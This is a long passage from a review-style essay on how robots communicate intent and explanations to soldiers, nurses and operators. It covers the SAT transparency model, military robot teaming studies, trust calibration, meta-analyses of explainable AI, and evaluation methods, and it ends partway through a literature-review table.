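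Commander's intent is a good model for how robots can communicate purpose and priorities, but its brevity suits them less well because it comes from leaving out the means. A soldier beside a moving vehicle needs to know the means, such as which side it will pass on, and has little use at that moment for the operation's end state.

The most useful practice to borrow is the backbrief, in which subordinates explain their plan to the senior commander so the commander can check that they have understood the intent. Suppose the robot at the back door had told the soldiers, "I will go to the back door and report anyone who comes through it." A soldier could have answered, "Report anyone who leaves from that side of the building." The robot would have stated its intent and also exposed a gap in the soldiers' own statement of intent before it moved.

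A robot's backbrief should describe the plan it is about to execute. Holder describes research on conversation by Clark and colleagues, which distinguishes repeating someone's words from showing understanding by rephrasing them. A person who can rephrase an order has probably understood it, but a robot's language model can rephrase an order without the planner having used any of it. A robot without an explicit planner may not have a plan to describe.

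Soldiers can check further by asking "what if" questions, which mission planners already do in table-top exercises. They could ask what the robot will do if somebody leaves through a side window. A robot with a planner can answer by adding the event to its map and planning again.

Commanders also use briefings, rehearsals, joint reconnaissance and visits to their subordinates, though Shattuck noted that there is often not enough time for all of them. Holder expects most checks to take place during planning. Once a mission is under way, soldiers and robots would exchange short messages such as "reached Waypoint 1" or "shots coming from rooftop".

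### The transparency model

The main framework for communication from robot to soldier is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. An older model by Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model lists what a robot or software agent must show for a person to reach each level of awareness of the agent itself. The laboratory's press release *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) describes the levels. The examples below are invented.

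| Level | What the agent shows | Example from a ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and plans | "Moving to the back door along the wall" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considers | "The yard is visible from the roof opposite" |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, their likelihood and any uncertainty | "Arriving in three minutes, probably unseen" |

In the terms used for the hospital robot, level 1 mainly communicates intent and level 2 gives an explanation. Level 3 gives a forecast, which can include the chance that the plan will fail. Experiments on "transparency" therefore often change several kinds of information at once. When performance improves, it may be because people learned the agent's plan, the reasons for it, or how likely it was to fail.

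### Managing several robots

The Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (IMPACT) project tested these ideas with one operator in charge of several unmanned vehicles. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, the operator selects a general outline for the mission, called a play, and sets priorities such as timeliness. Software agents then generate plans, and the display compares each plan with those priorities. The operator can choose a plan, change it or alter the priorities. This process is close to commander's intent, because the operator states what matters and the agents propose how to achieve it.

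In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct vehicles with the help of an agent that recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the agent did not take account of outside information such as the commander's intent.

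In these 2016 results, performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. The press release describes the benefit across the IMPACT experiments as better calibrated trust, meaning that people more often accepted the agent's plan when it was correct and rejected it when it was wrong. A display that only made the agent more persuasive would have led people to accept more wrong plans as well as more correct ones.

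The evidence on showing uncertainty is more mixed. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues found that operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface when it showed uncertainty, but the interface appeared to become less usable. In the two studies in *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), more transparency increased trust up to a point, but showing uncertainty as well did not increase it further.

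These findings are compatible. An agent that reveals its doubts gives people a reason to be careful, so their trust need not rise, and the extra information can help them choose well even if they find the display less pleasant to use. Designers who relied on operators' preferences might remove information that improved decisions.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

An infantry squad can't study two plans side by side, so the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies a squad, had a much simpler display. The experiments used a simulated version. The display showed the path of the robot and the squad, with icons for time, the main reason for the route and the robot's uncertainty, so that a soldier could take in all three SAT levels at a glance.

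According to the press release, transparency improved people's performance in this series of studies without adding to their perceived workload. Participants also rated the more transparent robot as more trustworthy, intelligent and human-like. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) reports that in one of the studies, from 2016, people rated the robot as more trustworthy when it conveyed its predicted outcomes and uncertainty, although its reliability had not changed.

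Higher trust in an equally reliable robot is an improvement only if people trusted it too little before. It is therefore important to measure which plans people accept, as the IMPACT studies did, as well as how they feel about the robot. Barnes and colleagues also warn that making an agent more human-like may have no lasting benefit. In the research they review, the agent's perceived reliability and people's insight into its reasoning influence operators more than human-like qualities do. Ning Wang and colleagues ran related experiments with a reconnaissance robot that explained its recommendations.

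The more often an automated system is right, the more readily people follow it when it is wrong. If a robot has chosen a safe route fifty times, a soldier may stop reading the icon that shows the reason for its choice, however clear the icon is, and would then miss the one time the reason was out of date.

Another limitation of the studies, which Barnes and colleagues acknowledge, is that each trial showed a single moment and didn't depend on earlier trials. In a real mission, a bad decision affects later choices. Barnes and colleagues therefore propose a version of the model in which the person and the agent continually exchange information and the person has the final say. For example, if a ground robot on its way to watch a bridge falls behind schedule, the operator can give more weight to timeliness and have the agent replan, or suggest sending an aircraft and ask the agent what would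 happen.

### When the robot asks questions

Two-way communication with a robot takes up a person's attention. *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) compared simulated robots that only gave information with robots that also asked for it. The task resembled a cordon and search, in which some soldiers seal off an area while others search a building. People found the robots that asked questions more animate, likeable and intelligent, but missed more targets while working with them.

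The 2022 study by Wright and colleagues used a similar task. Its 32 participants, aged 18 to 26, watched a simulated street and reported people and vehicles while a robot searched a building. Whenever somebody entered the area, the robot gave its assessment of that person and asked the participant whether it was right. For 15 participants, the exchange ended with their answer. For the other 17, the robot then said whether it agreed. Wright and colleagues call these styles "directive" and "nondirective" respectively, but in practice they differed by an extra message that the second group had to read.

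Everyone worked once in light traffic, with a new person or vehicle about every ten seconds, and once in heavy traffic, with one about every five seconds. The table shows how well they identified dangerous people.

| Traffic | Robot's behaviour after the answer | Correctly identified | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Says nothing | 92.8% | 4.2 s |
| Light | Says whether it agrees | 88.2% | 4.0 s |
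| Heavy | Says nothing | 86.1% | 4.0 s |
| Heavy | Says whether it agrees | 77.0% | 6.0 s |

The two-second difference in heavy traffic was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The researchers considered the sample too small for many of their tests and relied on effect sizes instead. They also made many comparisons, so a single significant result is weak evidence. The robot's style had no measurable effect on trust or situation awareness.

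Participants whose robot replied had longer blinks, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental workload, but they did not report more mental demand. If this is right, a robot that replies may increase soldiers' workload without their noticing, and asking them about their workload would not reveal the increase.

The experiment measured the delay caused by the extra message but could not show any benefit from it, because the exchanges did not affect the mission's outcome. In the field, a robot that disagreed might have seen a weapon that the soldier had missed, which would be well worth a two-second delay. A sensible design might let the robot reply only when it disagrees, or only when its disagreement would change what somebody does next.

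More recent work has turned to groups of robots. In a 2025 pilot study by Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics Into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, operators directed a team of four robots. In one condition, operators set waypoints for each robot by hand. In the other, they set a single waypoint for the whole team and the robots coordinated their own movements. Mission time, perceived cognitive load and usability were very similar in both conditions, but how well operators could keep the robots in a wedge formation while staying aware of the situation differed significantly.

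In the pilot study, higher-level instructions required far less input but did not noticeably reduce the effort of operating the robots, possibly because operators spent the time they saved watching what the robots did on their own. The task was also simple, and the researchers plan to study more complex ones. The study adds little to the older evidence on whether stated reasons or predictions help, because it compared ways of directing robots rather than kinds of explanation.

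### Attention and broken links

Many of these difficulties also exist in a busy hospital, but several are much greater in combat. Holder notes a consistent push from several people operating one robot to one person in charge of several. If each of four robots reports every change of plan, the operator receives four times as many messages with no more attention to give them. The robots then need a shared rule for what to report, and it has to take into account the soldier's situation as well as their own.

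Barnes and colleagues argue that displays should match the time available. While people are planning, a display should help them compare outcomes, and during a mission it should show status at a glance. They think emergency reactions such as avoiding a collision are usually best left to the machine, because a person who has been watching passively may take over too late. An intent display is therefore more useful for warning people of what may happen soon than for prompting them to override a reaction already under way.

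Radio links may also fail, or the enemy may jam them. A robot that depends on frequent instructions will then stop, while one that can continue alone may do something nobody expects. Holder describes a 2003 proposal by Neely for human commanders, in which a long-lasting intent covers the whole operation and shorter-term updates add to it when units are connected. A robot could announce its own intent in the same way. Before it enters a tunnel, it might tell the squad, "If I lose contact, I will search for ten minutes and then return to the entrance." If the link then failed, the squad would know where to wait and when the robot was overdue.

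The robot may be unable to act as promised. If the tunnel collapses behind it, it may have to choose another exit and will be unable to tell anyone. People can use a log to find out later why it made that decision, but only if somebody recovers the robot or the log.

### An enemy who is watching

In combat, a light that shows a squad which way a robot will turn also shows a sniper, and a spoken announcement gives away the position of everyone nearby. Civilian work on intent communication usually assumes that it does no harm if more people understand the signal. Holder leaves enemy intent out of the framework and assumes that people and robots on the same team can question each other and expect truthful answers. This assumption is reasonable within a team, but it does not address an outsider who is listening.

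Some channels are more private than others. Barnes and colleagues mention touch and gesture as options when soldiers cannot use their voices. A vibrating band could alert one soldier that the robot is about to move. A robot can also move in ways that hide its goal from some observers. Both approaches make it harder to keep people safe, because an allied soldier without a band or a civilian in a doorway gets no warning.

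An enemy can also exploit a rule that a robot follows predictably. Holder gives "always give priority to casualty assistance" as an example of a rule that engineers might code. An enemy who knew this rule could stage a casualty to draw the robot away from the door it was watching. Priorities that help a robot's own side predict its behaviour therefore need protection, much like a patrol schedule.

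Forged messages could be more dangerous than intercepted ones. If an enemy can send "alley clear" in the robot's name, soldiers who have learned to rely on its statements will walk into the alley. The squad has to know that a statement comes from the robot, which is a separate question from whether it faithfully describes the robot's plan. Robots likewise have to know that the orders they receive are genuine. Holder lists recognising valid input from several people as a requirement for type 6.

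### Chains of command and responsibility for force

A soldier who sees a robot drive off may need to know who sent it. Suppose the squad leader has told it to stay close, and the company commander then orders it to watch a bridge. If the robot says only "Moving to the bridge", it states its intent correctly but leaves the squad leader wondering whether it has malfunctioned. If it adds "on company orders", he knows why it left and whom to contact if he still needs it. Because an order contains the intent of more than one level of command, the robot may also have to say which level's intent it is following when they conflict.

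The consequences are greatest when a machine can use force. In 2017, Holder did not expect autonomous agents to be authorised to use lethal force in the near future, but warned that any such agents would have to reason about the priority of targets, harm to civilians and whether to capture or kill. Barnes and colleagues consider a rule under which a system shoots down an incoming missile by itself once a deadline has passed. Because there is no time to explain such a decision as it happens, people have to understand the conditions under which the system will fire before they switch it on. A conditional plan is therefore again the useful thing to communicate.

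The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, as reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can differ from one weapon to another, and US policy does not require a person to approve each use of force separately. The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give feedback on the system's status. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must comply with the law of war, so they can't pass their responsibility to the software.

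The US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, include traceability, under which people should be able to audit methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's 2021 principles include explainability and traceability. British defence policy from 2022 calls for the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and for designers to provide the means to gain it.

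Such general principles do not specify what an operator should see in the seconds before a decision, or how to tell whether an explanation gives the system's actual reason or only a plausible one. An operator who approves an attack because the system labels the target "armed vehicle" has formally exercised judgement, but has little basis for it if the label came from a shadow and there is no time to look at the image. In that situation, the sensor image and an accurate indication of uncertainty may be more useful than a fluent explanation.

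An investigation needs the robot's own logs, as well as a record of what the system showed the operator and when, and of who could still have stopped the robot. The record should also include the intent that people gave the robot. Without it, an investigator looking into the robot at the back door would find only that it had followed its instructions.

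## What explanations do to trust and performance

An operator who can see how uncertain a system is may trust it less but make better decisions with it, so it is not enough to ask whether explanations increase trust. Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a robot to the robot's reliability. Accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

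### More trust and better calibrated trust

In a hypothetical example, a hospital robot inspects 100 supply trays and tells a nurse whether each one is complete. It is right about 80 of them. She can accept each verdict or decide the opposite, so she is correct whenever she rejects a wrong verdict.

| How the nurse decides | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
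|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 79 | 16 | 95 | 83 |
| With informative explanations | 76 | 6 | 82 | 90 |
| With explanations that only persuade | 80 | 19 | 99 | 81 |
| Accepting 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |

Without explanations, she accepts nearly all of the robot's verdicts. Informative explanations, such as "I counted twelve items, but the lid was hiding one corner," lead her to reject three more of the right verdicts, but also ten more of the wrong ones. She therefore makes seven more correct decisions, although her reliance falls from 95 to 82. A researcher who measured only how often she followed the robot would conclude that the informative explanations had damaged her trust, and would favour the persuasive ones, which leave her worse off than no explanations at all.

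In the last row, her reliance matches the robot's reliability exactly, yet she makes the worst decisions in the table. Her reliance has to vary with the case, so that she accepts the robot's verdict when the tray is open and checks it when the lid is on. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly points out that many studies ask for a single overall trust rating, even though calibration is a relation between trust and a system's actual capability, and changes as people gain experience with the system.

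The table gives all errors equal weight, but sending an incomplete tray to an operating theatre may be much worse than checking a complete one twice.

### A reconnaissance robot that explains its advice

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, tested explanations in a simulated mission. A participant and a robot searched eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting the gear on and taking it off took time, for example 30 seconds each way, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to start the whole town again.

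The robot made its decisions with a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is hidden. It assigned a probability to each possible danger and updated these probabilities with every sensor reading. It then estimated the outcomes of declaring a building safe or dangerous and chose the declaration with the higher expected reward. The reward rose with the number of buildings searched and the participant's health, and fell with the time taken.

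Each part of the model can fill in a sentence template. The probability that a building is safe becomes "I am 67% confident about this assessment," a sensor reading becomes a report that the robot has detected traces of chemicals, and the camera model can produce a warning that the camera misses armed gunmen 30% of the time. Because these values come from the model that makes the decision, the explanations are more likely to be faithful than sentences from a separate language model.

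The experiment compared four ways of reporting:

- The robot gave only its verdict on the building.
- It added what its chemical sensor and its camera had found, and advice about the gear.
- It added the findings of the chemical sensor, the camera and a microphone that could pick up suspicious conversations.
- It added how confident it was, as a percentage.

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people online, and each completed three missions with one version of the robot. Half of the versions were always right, while the others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. The table shows the averages for the robot with the faulty camera.

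| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt they understood its decisions (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The last two versions did significantly better than the first two on every measure except how often people followed the robot. The two-sensor explanation failed because it did not help people decide what to do. A participant who had worked out that the camera was faulty still could not tell whether there were gunmen inside. With the microphone, participants could check one sensor against another, and with the confidence percentage, they could adopt a rule such as wearing the gear whenever it fell below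 75%.

These averages also roughly indicate whether people became better calibrated. A decision is correct if the person follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. If the robot was wrong equally often in both conditions, participants who heard its confidence followed about 15 more right recommendations and 5 fewer wrong ones per 100 decisions than those who heard only the verdict. Most of the gain therefore came from accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected, whereas in the tray example it came from rejecting bad advice.

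Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was always right. People still went against it in about 7% of their decisions. Their average trust in it was 6.46, only slightly higher than other participants' trust in the faulty robot that stated its confidence. A trust questionnaire therefore barely distinguishes a perfect robot from a faulty one that gives a useful explanation.

The improvement in mission success is probably exaggerated. Wang and colleagues tested the first two versions in one round and added the other two in a second round, after the two-sensor explanation had failed. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the published averages imply that success with the perfect robot was also higher in the second round (91% to 95%, compared with 75% to 78%), so something besides the explanations may have changed. The share of correct decisions with the perfect robot shows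 no such rise, so the improvement in decisions with the faulty robot is more convincing.

The researchers also excluded 18 participants with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations, or about 11% of the people in those conditions. If people who found the messages tiresome or confusing were more likely to drop out, the results make the explanations look better than they were.

### When explanations increase over-reliance

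People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment with this result, along with a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. The paper argues for requiring users to do something before accepting a recommendation, such as explaining why it might be wrong. This would have slowed the nurse with the trays, but she might have caught some of the 16 wrong verdicts she accepted.

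Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, found a similar effect in a study where people used a virtual learning assistant seven times. The assistant recommended which parts of a text to study for a quiz. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, explaining at the start how the system worked did not raise initial trust. Trust fell after a wrong recommendation, but it recovered significantly faster if the system offered an explanation, even though participants did not always open it. Interviews and comments suggested that having an explanation available made the system seem more transparent.

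That is useful for a company that wants customers to forgive its robot, but less clearly useful for the customers. They cannot learn from an explanation they have not read whether the error will happen again. Their trust should recover if the cause was a one-off, but not if the robot has a faulty camera.

In a more recent study, *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot gave information that contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to side with the robot, and most often explained the discrepancy by assuming that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. This happened whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. The paper calls this overtrust, but siding with the robot is a mistake only if it is less reliable than the person's memory, and a robot that has logged every dose may well be more reliable. The result is worrying mainly because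 more transparency did not make participants more discriminating.

Stating confidence worked well in the reconnaissance missions but has had mixed results since. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, stated confidence levels significantly improved calibration, but text explanations did not. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people benefited from being told beforehand about simple features of how the automation worked, but not from a valid measure of confidence given with each decision. As the task became harder, people followed the automation less, apparently because they were more sensitive to its rising error rate than to their own difficulties.

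The reconnaissance participants had a safe alternative, which may explain the difference. When the robot was unsure, they could put on the gear and lose a minute. If a task is as hard for the person as for the machine, a low confidence figure is a reason to doubt the machine but does not help the person find the right answer. For example, a nurse can open the lid of a tray if the robot is only 60% sure about it, but she has no comparable way to check whether a corridor will still be clear in ten minutes.

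The same explanation can also help one person and mislead another. Cau and Spano (2025) sorted participants by their need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who scored low but increased it among those who scored high. The average effect across both groups could be near zero even though the explanations affected each group.

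High trust tends to go with accepting wrong advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users' trust correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task, and with under-reliance at −0.90 to −0.74. These correlations use averages for each level of trust, which smooth out much of the variation between individual decisions, so trust would predict a single decision less well. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports only a modest correlation between trust and how often people follow advice.

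The basis of people's trust may matter as much as its level. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, which looks for signs of trust in brain activity, summarises an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency led them to correctly reject its proposals more often. This is the pattern one would hope for given the tray example, and a questionnaire that measured only how much people trusted the swarm would have missed it.

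### What meta-analyses show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The two most relevant here concern AI systems in general rather than robots.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate, but it is small by the usual conventions, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. The analysis measures how much people trust AI, not whether they should, so the persuasive explanations in the tray example would count as a success.

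Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked at whether people's decisions were correct. The analysis covers 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose from fixed options. It reports effects as standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
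|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | not given here |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect size of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who have only the advice, where 50% would mean no difference. The true effect is probably smaller, because the effect is larger in studies with a higher risk of bias and not significant in the most careful ones. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactual explanations had an estimated effect of −0.02, which is a warning for robotics researchers, who have put much effort into generating such explanations and little into testing them on users.

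*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) helps explain why individual studies can sound more positive. In some of them, people with AI advice and explanations did better than people on their own but worse than the AI would have done alone, and they would have done best by accepting every recommendation. A stricter standard is complementary performance, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. The nurse's 90 correct decisions beat the robot's 80, and would meet this standard if she made fewer than 90 without the robot.

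Robots may differ from the systems in these analyses because people often need a robot's explanation to coordinate with it, not to judge its advice. Haag counted only the accuracy of classifications, so a visitor might still benefit from knowing which way a robot will turn, even though the average effect was near zero. But that result is a good reason not to assume that explaining a robot's recommendations will improve people's decisions.

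Evidence from human-robot teams is thinner but points in a similar direction. In the 2022 rescue experiment described earlier, Verhagen and colleagues found that people trusted the robot significantly more if it communicated. People did not trust it more when it also gave reasons than when it only reported its actions and findings.

### What each measure can show

Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same explanation depending on what they measure. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues distinguish between the quality of an explanation's content, its effects, its faithfulness, and whether it came when someone needed it. They advise researchers to state which of these they are evaluating and to use several methods.

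| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How far people trust the robot, or feel they understand it | Whether the trust is justified and the understanding real |
| Putting video clips in order | Whether the robot's actions form a sequence that makes sense | Whether people know the reason for an action |
| Predicting the next action | Whether people have a working mental model of the robot | Whether they know why it acts that way |
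| Following right and wrong advice, counted separately | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Why people followed or rejected the advice |
| Task time | The cost of reading or hearing the explanation | Errors that the extra time prevented |
| Eye movements | Whether and when people looked at a signal | Whether they understood it |

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies, 60 of which used them. The many different scales make studies hard to compare, and questions written for one kind of machine may not suit another. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the reconnaissance missions, participants who heard only a confidence percentage felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the percentage contains no information about that. From the percentage alone, they could not have known that the camera was broken.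 Participants also felt they understood the perfect robot better than the faulty one, perhaps because it never made a mistake they had to explain.

The Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST) is designed to measure transparency more directly. The researcher cuts a video of a robot into clips, and participants put them in order. The first and last clips are worth two points each, and the clips in between are worth two points in total. Up to two more points come from questions about the robot's intention, what the participant expected it to do and how confident they were, for a maximum of eight.

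In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi used the task to compare explanations of a robot that moved and folded cloths. The average was 6.63 with no explanation, 7.19 with short captions such as "Folding the cloth", and 5.75 with detailed ones. When captions appeared only to alert people to the robot's actions, for instance after a failure, the averages were 5.95 for short captions and 6.73 for detailed ones. The paper suggests that short explanations are enough to improve transparency, but none of the differences were significant.

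The task also limits what the study could find. People who saw no explanation already scored 6.63 out of 8, which left little room for improvement. Most people know that a robot must pick up a cloth before putting it down, so they can order the clips without understanding the robot. The captions also described what the robot was doing rather than explaining why.

Prediction is a stricter test of understanding. Wachowiak and colleagues describe two versions. In forward simulation, people see a new situation and say what the robot will do. In counterfactual simulation, they see a decision with its explanation and say what would have to change for the robot to decide differently. A nurse who has watched the delivery robot turn left every morning could pass the first test without knowing that staff have closed the short corridor, but she would fail the second because she could not say that reopening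 the corridor would change the route. Forward simulation is usually enough to test an announcement of intent, while counterfactual simulation comes closer to testing what the nurse needs from an explanation.

Studies that measure task time should also measure errors. An explanation meant to make people check a decision should slow them down, which would look like a failure in a study that reports only speed. Behaviour, such as following advice, is a better measure than opinion, but only if researchers separate right advice from wrong. The reconnaissance study reported that the overall rate of following advice rose by about ten points with confidence statements. That rise alone could mean either that people judged the advice better or that they followed it blindly.

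Eye movements are most useful for timing explanations. In 2022, Wachowiak and colleagues analysed people's gaze while they played a cooperative cooking game with a software agent. They identified moments when players were confused or the agent had made an error by having players comment afterwards on a recording of their game. If gaze reliably reveals confusion, a robot could use it to offer an explanation without waiting for a question. But a long look at a robot can mean confusion, interest or caution, and someone may notice a robot's turn signal in their peripheral vision without looking at it.

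None of these measures of people can establish whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers have to test that on the robot itself.

### Why the results may not carry over

Many of the experiments took place on a screen. Cohen and colleagues found high accuracy for text and speech using short online clips. People in a museum understood Schreiter and colleagues' robot less well than people online did, which shows how much the setting can matter. In the reconnaissance missions, participants risked nothing worse than having to start again. A screen may even reverse an effect. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a literature review which found that people tend to start with low trust in robots and gain trust with experience, whereas trust in virtual agents often starts high and then falls. An explanation that usefully lowers trust in a program could therefore be wrong for a robot that people do not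 yet trust.

In some studies, a person played the robot. In Chiou and colleagues' 2021 Minecraft search, for example, it was a member of the research team. This lets researchers test an explanation before building software that can produce it, but it also leaves out the mistakes software would make. A human operator understands a badly worded question, knows why the robot stopped and does not report a crowd that isn't there. Such studies show what a good explanation could achieve, and a working robot will probably achieve less.

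Most participants meet the robot only once. Even the reconnaissance study, which took up to 90 minutes, reported averages over all three missions, so its results do not show whether people learned when to doubt the robot. A single-session experiment also cannot detect changes that happen over months. For example, a nurse might discover that a robot that says it is "80% sure" is right only half the time, or she might stop listening to its explanations.

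Small samples are a further problem. After Nair and colleagues excluded people who failed their control questions, the five groups had between 6 and 21 members. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, the size Haag found, a study would need nearly 2,000 people in each of two groups. Even an effect of 0.5 would require about 63 per group. Studies with a few dozen participants will miss most real effects, and the effects that reach significance will tend to look larger than they are. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend registering hypotheses in advance, justifying the sample size with a calculation like this, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

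Researchers often write the explanations themselves. Nair and colleagues captioned each video by hand, knowing exactly what the robot was doing. Wang and colleagues generated the content from the robot's model, but they had built the fault into the camera and designed the two successful explanations to help people cope with it. A hospital using a robot would not know in advance which sensor would fail. If every explanation in an experiment is true, the results cannot show whether people would notice a false one.

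## Is intent communication underexplored?

The experiments on trust and performance mostly tested how robots justify their advice or describe what they are doing. Hardly any asked whether a person could safely act on what a robot said it would do next. It is tempting to conclude that researchers have neglected intent communication. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. People near a robot have to predict what it will do.
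2. The robot's ordinary behaviour and the setting often do not tell them enough.
3. Researchers pay less attention to intent communication than to explaining past actions, or to helping robots infer what people intend.
4. The difference is not just one of vocabulary, with the same research going on under other names.

### Do people need to be told?

Someone who misjudges which way a delivery robot will go can get hurt. Cohen and colleagues cite a September 2025 *Washington Post* video in which a man on a mobility scooter filmed a collision with a delivery robot, although a signal of the robot's intended direction might not have prevented the collision.

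Robots could predict what people will do, instead of people having to predict the robots. Many robots already stop when somebody comes too close, and *MINT-RVAE* (2025) uses people's poses and emotions in camera images to predict whether they intend to interact with a robot. In the hallway experiment by Goyal and colleagues, participants gave the best ratings to the two robots that adapted to where people were walking. But a robot that stops for everybody will get little done in a busy hospital. Pascher and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which people could get closer to a robot without triggering its safety shutdown if it projected its intent onto the floor. People need to predict a robot mainly when they have to act before it does. For example, a porter may need to know whether to hold the lift, and the robot can't help with that by adapting to the porter.

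People can often predict what a robot will do even if it gives no signal. A nurse who has seen a robot turn left every morning expects it to turn left today, and pedestrians can usually tell from a car's speed whether it is going to stop. But people who saw only the ordinary movements of the four-legged robot Spot did no better than chance at predicting its next move. The premise that people need a signal is therefore true of a robot standing at a junction, or of a plan that depends on something that has not happened yet, but it is much less convincing for a robot already moving along a familiar route.

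### What the reviews counted

The third premise is about quantities, and several literature reviews provide numbers. Anjomshoae and colleagues recorded the reasons for making robots and software agents explain themselves in the 62 papers they reviewed in 2019. They could record more than one reason per paper.

| Motive | Papers |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 28 |
| Trust | 22 |
| Collaboration | 16 |
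| Intent communication | 12 |
| Control | 8 |
| Education | 4 |
| Debugging | 3 |

Intent communication comes fourth, with 12 out of 62 papers, but the reviewers sorted papers loosely. They put a paper on the SAT model, whose first level shows an agent's goals and plans, under transparency and collaboration but not under intent. Gong and Zhang's paper has "intention signaling" in its title but appears only under collaboration. The reviewers excluded work on explicable robots, yet they counted a 2015 experiment on legible motion. Slightly different rules could have added several papers to the count, so it is weak evidence that intent communication is neglected.

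The table also does not show that the other papers are about the past. The review puts four papers in a category called "post-hoc explanations", but it uses that term for explanations that do not necessarily trace the reasoning behind a decision, whatever their timing.

A later review, *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024), did look at timing. It narrowed 803 search results to 22 papers, the newest from 2023. In 11 of these, the robot explains its behaviour in real time. In four others it explains beforehand, and in the remaining seven it presumably explains afterwards. On these figures, only about a third of the methods are limited to explaining the past.

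The rest do not necessarily communicate intent. A robot that says "I am going round a trolley" when it is already halfway round is explaining itself in real time, but the visitor has already had to move. Between 4 and 15 of the 22 methods could give people information early enough to be useful, and the published table does not allow a more precise figure.

Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues also report that 16 of the 22 methods answer a user's question. This is weak evidence that most robots explain themselves only when asked, because in three of the five databases the search accepted only papers containing one of a few set phrases, including "answering questions". The 16 also include Gong and Zhang's method, even though their program decides when to speak. The search terms did not include "intent" or "legibility", so the review cannot measure how much work there is on either.

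The comparison with human intent comes from Pascher and colleagues. They searched three databases for papers that mention robots together with some form of "intent" or "intend", then filtered the results for terms related to communication and motion. This left 822 papers, which they screened by hand.

| Result of the screening | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dropped: conveys the human's intent to the robot | 305 |
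| Dropped: system design, including mathematical models of motion planning | 220 |
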